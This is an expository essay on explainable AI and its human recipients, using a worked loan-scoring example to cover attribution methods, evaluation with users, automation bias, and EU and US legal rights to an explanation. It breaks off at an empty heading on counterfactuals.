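# Human factors in explainable AI: designing and testing explanations for the people who receive them

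## What an AI explanation is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and studies accounts of why an AI system gave a particular output. It is needed because a machine-learning model is a large set of numbers fitted to past data, and a person who inspects those numbers learns little about why the model refused a loan or flagged a scan. An explanation gives the person something smaller to look at instead, such as a bar chart, a highlighted image, or a sentence or two. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input, such as the words of a document, relate to the model's output.

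The recipient of an explanation is the person who reads it and has to use it. Recipients include a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down, the loan officer who must confirm or overturn the refusal, a physician weighing a suggested diagnosis, a developer looking for faults in a model, and an auditor checking the model for a regulator.

### One refusal, five explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 50:

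score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 30 thousand and two missed payments scores 40 + 15 − 16 = 39, and the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 36 thousand and one missed payment, and scores 50. Most explanations the lender could give her take one of five forms.

A feature attribution assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the output. It needs a point of comparison, which here is the average applicant.

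| | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Points per unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 36 | −6 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Score | 39 | 50 | −11 | | −11 |

The shares add up to the gap between her score and the average. Each share is the input's weight times its distance from the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the same calculation for the SHAP method when the model is a weighted sum like this one and the inputs are assumed to vary independently of one another.

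Most models are not simple sums, so the shares depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. If the lender takes off 4 more points from anyone who has both an income under 35 thousand and at least two missed payments, our applicant scores 35. If we start from the average applicant and lower the income first, the score falls by 3, and then by 12 when we add the extra missed payment. If we add the missed payment first, the score falls by 8, and then by 7 when we lower the income. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives −5 to income and −10 to missed payments when the average applicant is the only point of comparison. Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions together: the shares sum to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never shrinks when the model changes in a way that increases that input's contribution.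 On images, software usually draws the shares as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ to change the output. With her two missed payments, the applicant would have needed an income of 52 thousand to be approved. With only one, she would have needed 36 thousand. With none, her present income would have been enough, giving her a score of 55. All three statements are true, so the lender has to choose which to show her, and she may not be able to act on any of them.

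Similar examples are past cases that resemble the one at hand, together with their outcomes. The lender might show her one applicant with an income of 32 thousand and two missed payments, who failed with 40, and another with 36 thousand and one missed payment, who passed with 50. She then has to work out for herself why their outcomes differed.

Some models are simple enough to read directly. The lender's formula contains three numbers and a pass mark, so the lender could print it on the application form. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a weighted sum, nobody can be expected to understand why the model gave its answer, even if they can inspect every weight.

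A language-model explanation is text written by a language model to explain its own answer or another system's output. For the lender, it could read, "Your application fell short mainly because of missed payments, and your income was also somewhat low." This is probably the easiest form of explanation to read. But a language model can write just as fluently that the applicant had changed jobs too often, even though the formula contains nothing about jobs. How convincing an explanation looks doesn't show how accurately it reflects what drove the output.

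### One output and the whole system

Researchers call explanations of a whole model global and explanations of a single output local. The printed formula is global because it covers every applicant, and the −3 and −8 are local because they apply to only one. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) classifies counterfactuals as local and says feature attributions can be either. Haag treats similar examples as global because they illustrate how the model behaves in general.

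The distinction matters because a correct local explanation can mislead people about the system. An applicant with an income of 60 thousand and one missed payment scores 62. Attribution gives +12 to income and nothing to missed payments, since one is the average number. Anyone who saw only her explanation could conclude that the lender ignores missed payments, when each one lowers the score by 8 points. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A loan officer deciding one case needs to trust the prediction, but the manager who decides whether to buy the scoring software needs to trust the model, and one explanation will not provide that trust.

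### Four steps from production to action

An explanation helps only if the lender's software produces it and the recipient reads it, understands it, and acts on it. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Producing the explanation can go wrong even when the score is correct. For example, the formula gives 39, but the software that writes the letter wrongly gives the applicant's employment history as the reason. Or a programmer sets the comparison to the average *approved* applicant but labels it "average", so the shares are correct for that comparison but not for the one the label describes.

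An accurate letter may also go unread. The −3 and −8 are on the fourth page, under the data-protection notice, and the applicant stops reading at "declined". A loan officer with sixty files to clear before lunch may never open the panel that shows them.

People can read an explanation and still misunderstand it. The applicant sees −3 next to "income" and thinks she earned 3 thousand too little, when she is actually 22 thousand short if nothing else changes. Or she sees that missed payments lowered her score the most and concludes that one fewer would have got her approved, when it would have raised her score only to 47. People can also feel that they have understood when they have not. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved people's own sense of understanding, while results on objective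 tests were mixed.

Finally, a person may understand an explanation perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose both missed payments belong to another customer with the same name, so the correct score is 55. The loan officer understands that the missed payments caused the refusal, and his file contains a letter from the bank admitting the mix-up. He confirms the refusal anyway, because overturning it requires a form and a supervisor's signature, or because he assumes that the computer has already taken the letter into account.

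### From MYCIN to language models

Researchers met most of these problems long before machine learning dominated the field. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them, using if-then rules collected from medical experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would tell a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis turned this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

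*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which the program MYCIN prompts the user to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. It lists the conditions already established (for instance, that the organism is rod-shaped) separately from the one it still needs to establish. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal that the rule serves. Typing HOW displays the evidence for any one condition. For one laboratory finding, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the user entered it.

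In a later survey of 200 physicians, the project found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that explanations matter for more than acceptance, because doctors are morally and legally accountable for what they do and must understand a recommendation well enough to take responsibility for acting on it.

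MYCIN's explanations accurately recorded the program's steps but did not give medical students what they needed to understand the medicine. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules and found it "surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for them. For example, one rule bars tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The experts had never put that reason into the program, so it could show students only the rule. MYCIN also could not justify the order in which it tried its rules for a given goal, which was the order in which people had typed them in.

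Learned models have no expert-written rules that a program could translate into English, so researchers looked for ways to explain them from outside. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, with words deleted from a text or patches of a photograph greyed out. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a small weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The weights of that sum are the explanation. LIME works on any classifier because it needs only inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no simple sum will describe the model well if its behaviour is too irregular even near that one input.

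They also tested the method with people. In one test they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The shift is large, but some of it may come from having more time to think, because no comparison group took a second look without the explanations. The flaw was also easy to recognize, since anyone can see that snow does not make a dog a wolf. The lender's applicant has no such common knowledge for judging whether 8 points is a fair deduction for a missed payment.

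SHAP followed in 2017, when Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, were versions of a single additive scheme. LIME and SHAP became standard references for researchers who run user studies. In May 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme was designed to test whether an explanation improves the user's mental model of the system (her working idea of how it behaves), and whether a better mental model improves her performance and helps her judge when to trust the system. The plan called for experiments in which people did the same task with full, partial or no explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

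Language models then changed who receives explanations and how often. MYCIN users had to learn commands, and LIME users generally had to write code, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a reply in complete sentences. Explanations now take almost no effort to produce and much less effort to read, but understanding them and acting on them are about as hard as before.

### Judging a display by what its operators do

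DARPA's decision to measure users' performance reflects an older idea from human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines and tries to fit the machines to the people. Its practitioners judge a display by what operators do with it, so they would consider an altimeter bad if pilots liked it but misread it. Gunning and Aha apply the same standard when they write that researchers must assess an explanation by how it aids its users, which requires experiments with people, even if an automatic measure would be more convenient. By that standard, the lender's screen is good if officers who use it confirm the right refusals and overturn the wrong ones.

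Research on aviation and healthcare also identified automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's recommendations. The loan officer with the bank's letter was prone to this error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people who "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of mistake. The officer commits an error of commission when he follows a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, and an error of omission when he approves a forged application because no warning appeared on the screen.

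Both kinds appeared in an experiment on software that warns prescribers about mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a mistake, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software, and most of the errors they missed were serious.

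The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, now names automation bias explicitly and obliges providers to enable awareness of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Physicians have also begun to worry about automation bias when they use language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. It predicts that language models that advise doctors will lead them into errors of both kinds.

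## Define success by what the recipient must be able to do

We can't call an explanation good until we know who will read it and what that person has to do next. A screen that serves the loan officer well may be useless to everyone else. The officer has to find out whether an entry in the file is wrong. The applicant has to decide whether to dispute the refusal or wait and apply again. An auditor has to work out whether the formula treats thousands of applicants lawfully.

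### People ask why this and not that

Much of the argument for starting with the recipient comes from outside computer science. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Its first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil.

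Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. If a user asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that spiders have eight legs and beetles have six. Leg counts don't help a user who asks why a picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, because both have six. That user needs to know the number of eyes, which in Miller's simplified table is five for flies and two for beetles.

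The loan applicant may have a foil in mind that the lender hasn't thought of. Suppose her brother, who also earns 30 thousand but has missed no payments, scored 55 and got his loan. If she wants to know why the lender refused her and approved him, the answer is her two missed payments, since their incomes are the same. The feature attribution in her letter is correct, but it doesn't answer her question because it compares her with the average applicant and so takes off 3 points for income.

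Miller also found that people expect an explainer to select one or two causes from a very large number. The pass mark and the lender's decision to go into business both contributed to the refusal, but the applicant doesn't want to hear about either. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite experiments showing that when people look for a cause, they tend to imagine undoing events that are close to the outcome, abnormal, or under somebody's control.

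Finally, explanations are social, in that people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. An officer with ten years at the lender knows that missed payments count against an applicant, so telling him wastes his time, but the applicant may not know it. Miller adds that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them, so the applicant would probably not be satisfied to hear that most people with a record like hers default on their loans.

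All this evidence concerns how people explain things to each other. Miller expects it to carry over to software because people attribute human traits to artificial agents. That is a reasonable starting point, but it needs testing. The findings also describe what people ask for and accept, which may differ from what helps them do a job.

### Three ways to test an explanation

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argue that AI researchers, including the three of them, build explanations for themselves. They take the argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for people like themselves. The experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help anyone else.

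To support the charge, Miller and colleagues went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, one based its account of explanation on social-science research. Four reported tests with people, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers, to which the question didn't apply. One of the four was the LIME paper, which reported its own experiments with people but didn't draw on the social sciences. Miller and colleagues say the scan was only illustrative.

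Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were relying on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which have since become standard vocabulary.

The most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do the real task. For the lender, loan officers would decide on loan files. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people, since a note from an experienced colleague might help the officer just as much.

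Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. A participant might see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, she sees an applicant's details and an explanation and predicts the software's output. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and says what would change it. Answers to the two simulation tasks can be wrong, so a participant is less likely to pass them just because she likes the explanation.

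Functionally grounded evaluation needs no people. A computer might count the inputs an explanation mentions, or remove the inputs it ranks highest and check whether the model's score changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have shown that the type of explanation is understandable. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

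Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A developer who claims to have produced shorter explanations can count the words. If she claims that the explanations will help loan officers catch more mistakes, she needs to test them with loan officers, or at least with people doing a very similar task.

### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how often researchers provide this evidence. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people. The team reviewed those 253 by hand and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human study, and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254, which is the figure behind the title.

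That figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it counted a paper among the 253 only if a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "User study" and "participants" didn't count. For example, the abstract of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describes a user study with 200 people but contains none of the required pairs. The search would therefore include it among the papers on explainable AI but not among those that might have tested with people.

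Suh and colleagues arrived at 0.7% by counting all 18,001 papers that lacked the terms as having no human study, without anyone reading them. They point out that the share would be only 7% even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, but nothing in their method limits the error to that. They also write that none of the papers in Miller and colleagues' scan included empirical testing, but the scan's table lists four on-topic papers that did.

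Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, covered far fewer papers but read the main text of each. They took papers from twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and kept the 312 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only examples that looked convincing. About one in five evaluated the method with users. If the same share of Suh and colleagues' collection had done so, it would contain about 3,650 papers with a human study instead of 128.

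The two collections differ, so their numbers should differ too. Suh and colleagues counted papers that only apply an existing method, and some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where a test with users may be irrelevant. Nauta and colleagues left out the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are much more common, and they didn't read appendices. One in five is the better estimate for new methods at AI conferences, but it is still low for a field whose purpose is to make systems understandable to people.

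Tests in real use are probably even rarer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey of explanations for language-processing models, describes them as rare in its area because they take a long time and each is specific to one application.

Human studies can also be weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors, and a method can pass either test without helping anyone do anything.

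### The case for faithfulness

Some researchers exclude people from evaluations of explanations on principle. They worry that people reward plausibility (how convincing an explanation looks), when what matters is faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what drove the output). Nauta and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that a plausible explanation does not necessarily describe the model's reasoning truthfully.

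Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a learned model that penalises certain postcodes. One explanation method correctly reports that the applicant's postcode lowered her score by 9 points, while another wrongly attributes the drop to her missed payments. If we ask loan officers which explanation is better, many will choose the second, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan. The method that hides the model's fault would therefore get the better rating in the survey.

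An explanation that looks wrong is also hard to interpret. Gilpin and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, note that the model's reasoning may be faulty or the explanation method may have misreported it. The explanation alone doesn't show which, so the officer who sees "postcode" doesn't know whether to complain about the scoring model or the software that explains it.

A heatmap over a photograph can be convincing even when it is uninformative about the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that saliency maps can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image and has no access to the model. But if the model labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird's outline, a viewer will readily believe the map shows what the model relied on. A developer can check by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers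 and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

The social science that Miller recommends provides some of the best evidence for this side. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg report that people don't judge an explanation mainly by whether the cause is likely to be true. They also cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in which people preferred simpler explanations over more probable ones more strongly than was justified. Ancona and colleagues, cited in Nauta and colleagues' review, conclude that user studies penalise methods that closely reflect the model when the model does something complicated or unexpected.

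User studies also face practical objections. Small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. Critics in the same review say that results from user studies are rarely comparable, and that testing a design too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. Miller and colleagues partly agree. They don't ask for an experiment with people in every paper, and they consider substitute measures valid, especially early in development.

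Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by changing the model. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, calls for models that people can read for high-stakes decisions. Suh and colleagues summarise her distinction as one between adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards and designing a model from the start around what experts in the field understand. The lender could follow her advice by keeping its formula and printing it.

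That would show whether the explanation is faithful, but not whether anyone can use it. Suh and colleagues found a few papers in which researchers built models with experts' help but never tested whether experts understood the result. They cite research in which experts greatly overestimated their understanding of methods they had helped design.

### What each standard can and cannot replace

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning rules out using approval as evidence of faithfulness, but it applies much less to tests of performance. If a plausible but false explanation persuades officers to confirm wrong refusals, their error rate will rise even if they like the explanation, and an experiment that includes wrong refusals will show the increase.

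Good performance doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, though. The officers may do well because they check the file carefully whatever the screen shows. Or the explanation may be false in a way the test doesn't expose. If every file in the test comes from one town, a method that conceals the effect of postcodes will do no harm until the lender opens a branch elsewhere.

Sometimes the task itself also requires a faithful explanation. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a true account of the model, and an applicant who asks why the lender refused her needs the actual reason. In those cases, a false explanation fails even if readers find it clear and act on it quickly.

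A faithfulness score cannot show that an explanation is useful. A complete list of a model's weights would score perfectly and might help nobody. Smaller differences in the score may not matter to readers either. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, only some reductions in faithfulness made people worse at predicting the system's output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* warns that measuring faithfulness is very difficult for explanations that rank inputs by importance.

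A developer needs both computed checks and tests with loan officers, and should usually run the computed checks first because they take less effort. She can check a hundred variants of a method overnight, discard the ones that describe the model inaccurately, and test the few that remain with loan officers. This avoids wasting the officers' time on false explanations. Computed checks alone would give her no evidence that the explanations help the officers.

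### Writing the specification

Before testing anything, the developer has to write down what the recipient must be able to do. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes a separate step in which designers find out what the task and the user require, then use the answers to guide their choice of algorithm. A useful specification covers who the recipient is, what she already knows, what she must do, how long she has, and how much error is tolerable.

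Some systems don't need explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of machines that sort letters by postal code. They think people can do without an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long use has shown that the system works. They trace the need for explanation to "incompleteness", which means that the designers left out something that matters to the decision when they turned the problem into mathematics. For example, the lender's software receives an income and a number of missed payments, but not the letter in which the bank admits that the payments belong to someone else.

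Looking for this gap is a good way to decide what to ask of the recipient. The officer is useful because he has the file. If he saw only the two numbers the software uses, he could do little more than repeat its arithmetic.

An explanation can contain only what the recipient has the knowledge and time to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model if it confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care only about whether decisions are ethical. Someone deciding at a patient's bedside has to understand the explanation quickly, but a scientist may be willing to spend hours on it.

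To find out what the recipient must do, designers can begin with her questions. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of questions that people ask about AI systems. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes "Why Not" and "How to be That" among its question types. For the applicant, these become "Why didn't you approve me?" and "What would I have to change to be approved?" She may ask the first to find a mistake and the second to plan her next year, so designers also have to ask what she will do with the answer.

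Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers that question in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. Each participant imagined using an AI system at work and talked through a mock-up of its screen. The doctors had to choose a drug dose for a patient, and the teachers had to place students in computer-science courses. The researchers drew up 12 categories of information from the interviews, which averaged 72 minutes, and connected them to 60 actions.

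| Theme | Information that participants wanted | Examples of what they would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Which variables led to it; what other inputs would have produced | Consider other options; change a decision |
| How people made the model | Technical details and accuracy; the makers' assumptions about users; sources of data | Decide whether to use the system |
| The user's surroundings | Outside sources they trust; qualifications of the makers and other users; other users' experiences; who else is involved in the decision | Compare the output with other knowledge; consult a colleague |
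| Accountability | How to get help or report an error; consequences for the user; consequences for people such as patients and parents | Request support; talk to a patient's family |

Only five of the 12 categories, those in the first two rows, concern the model and its development. Participants mentioned outside sources, such as research papers and teaching standards, more than any other kind of information. One doctor said they would take a pain specialist's rejection of the AI's advice more seriously than a third-year resident's. A teacher who saw an accuracy of 95% wanted to know what happened to the other 5%. A chart of feature contributions would give participants one of the 12 kinds of information they asked for.

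Of the 60 actions, people take 13 within the AI system, such as requesting more information, and 17 outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. Mansi and colleagues call the other 30 mental-state actions, such as comparing the output with what one already knows. Mental-state actions came up about 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 270 times for actions outside the system and 200 for actions within it.

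The catalogue is useful for reminding designers of things they have forgotten. It is weaker evidence of what people do, because the 14 participants described how they would use a screen that didn't respond to them, and nobody watched them work. The mental actions also need care because they include changes of belief, such as one doctor trusting the application more in response to information about the model's variables. A specification that accepted this as success would be measuring approval again.

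Designers can restate each mental action as something an observer could check. For example, they could replace "The officer understands the score," which is too vague to test, with "The officer can point to the entry that would reverse the refusal if it were corrected," which has a right answer.

### A specification for a loan officer

The lender might write the following for the officer who reviews its refusals. The figures are invented, and a real lender would take them from its own records and costs.

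| | |
|---|---|
| Who | A loan officer who reviews every refusal before the letter goes out |
| What he knows | The lender's rules and everything in the applicant's file, including letters that the software never receives; no statistics |
| What he must do | Find any entry that the file contradicts, work out whether the corrected score reaches 50, and overturn the refusal if it does |
| Time | Four minutes per file, which is sixty files in a four-hour morning |
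| Tolerable error | He overturns at least 90% of the wrong refusals and no more than 2% of the right ones |

The last row needs two numbers because the officer could meet a single target by doing nothing. Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong. In twenty mornings the officer reviews 1,200 files, of which 60 are wrong refusals and 1,140 are right ones. If he confirms every refusal without opening a file, he is correct 95% of the time but overturns none of the 60 wrong refusals.

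An officer who only just meets the specification overturns 54 of the 60 wrong refusals and misses six. He also overturns about 23 of the right ones, so the lender makes about 23 loans that its own rules forbid. A manager can decide whether those numbers are acceptable. If she lowers the limit on wrongly overturned refusals to 1%, the number of forbidden loans falls to about 11. But officers who are afraid of overturning a good decision will probably leave more wrong refusals in place, so she may have to relax the requirement for overturning those.

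The specification can also expose a fault in a faithful explanation. Suppose an applicant's record shows two missed payments that belong to another customer. Her score is 39, and the attribution shows −8 for missed payments. The officer finds the bank's letter, adds the 8 points back, gets 47, and confirms the refusal. But the −8 is relative to an average applicant, who has missed one payment. Removing both payments adds 16 points, which brings her to 55, enough for the loan. The officer used the chart to find the right entry but still made the wrong decision, so the explanation would have met a specification that only required him to name the most important factor.

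The first version will probably contain mistakes. Mansi and colleagues use the example of software that gives child-welfare workers a risk score for each case. Its designers might expect workers to change their decisions after seeing the score, then learn from interviews that the workers mainly want to consult a colleague and share their reasons. Similarly, the lender could find that officers want to phone the bank before they overturn a refusal. Four minutes is not enough for that, so the lender would have to allow more time or let them set the file aside.

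It should also record separately whether the officer found the wrong entry and whether he overturned the refusal. If he finds the entry every time but still confirms the refusal, the lender should look at the paperwork required to overturn a refusal before changing the explanation.

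## Explain a decision to the person it affects

The applicant didn't choose the lender's software and can't inspect it. The loan officer has the file and other cases to compare it with, but the applicant has only a letter.

An applicant who is refused a loan can ask for a correction if the lender used a wrong entry in her records. If the entries are right but she thinks the decision was unfair or unlawful, she can contest it. Otherwise she can try to change her circumstances and apply again. The explanation "Your missed payments counted against you" is enough to make her check her payment record, but it isn't detailed enough for her to plan what to change over the next year.

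### What European data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions like hers in two articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, when the law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision, but neither article does, and lawyers argued for years over whether the recital created a right to one.

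The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided that it does. A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good, and would tell her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

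An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert thought it should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

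The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form that the person can understand. A complex mathematical formula would not meet that standard, and neither would a detailed description of every step.

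Our lender's formula, with its three numbers and a pass mark, is probably simple enough to print, especially if the lender fills in the applicant's own figures. A list of a thousand weights would almost certainly fail. The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

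The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. CK had received information that contradicted the decision, and the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the actual result. But a recipient can't tell whether a letter is faithful by reading it. The judgment helps a little, because a company that claims trade secrecy must now give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

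The applicant's right to see her data is separate from her right to the reasons. The judges based the first right on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give her access to the data so that she can check it. She should ask for both, because even a clear account of how the lender treats missed payments won't show her that one of the payments belongs to somebody else.

All this depends on the decision being automated in the sense of Article 22. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court read the article broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. A bureau's score can therefore fall under the article even if a bank makes the final decision. Our lender produces its own scores and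 has an officer review every refusal. The lender can argue that its decisions fall outside Article 22 if the officer really checks the file, but that argument is weak if he confirms whatever the screen shows.

### The AI Act's right and its starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would cover the applicant even if the officer checked her file carefully. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness, evaluate workers or help judges apply the law. The person affected can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The applicant's explanation should therefore include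 what the officer did as well as what the software calculated.

The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical impact because of the existing GDPR right. That is likely for fully automated decisions. Article 86 could matter more for decisions that a person reviews, which are more common than fully automated ones in lending and hiring.

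On a plain reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is hard to establish. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social-affairs ministry, gave that date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amendment didn't postpone it.

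A lender could dispute that reading by arguing that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. It could also cite Article 111(2), as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under that article, high-risk systems already in use before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that installed its software in 2025 and never redesigned it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

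According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026), organisations also have extra time before they must tell people that they use such a system. An applicant is unlikely to ask about software she has never heard of. Until a court or the Commission settles these points, she can rely more safely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

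For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use software. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low.

The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons behind a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short, which amounts to a feature attribution without the numbers. Our applicant scored 8 points below the average applicant on missed payments and 3 below on income, so her notice would list missed payments and then income.

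That notice would help her find a mistake in her record, but it wouldn't show her how far she was from approval.

### Counterfactuals as a route to action

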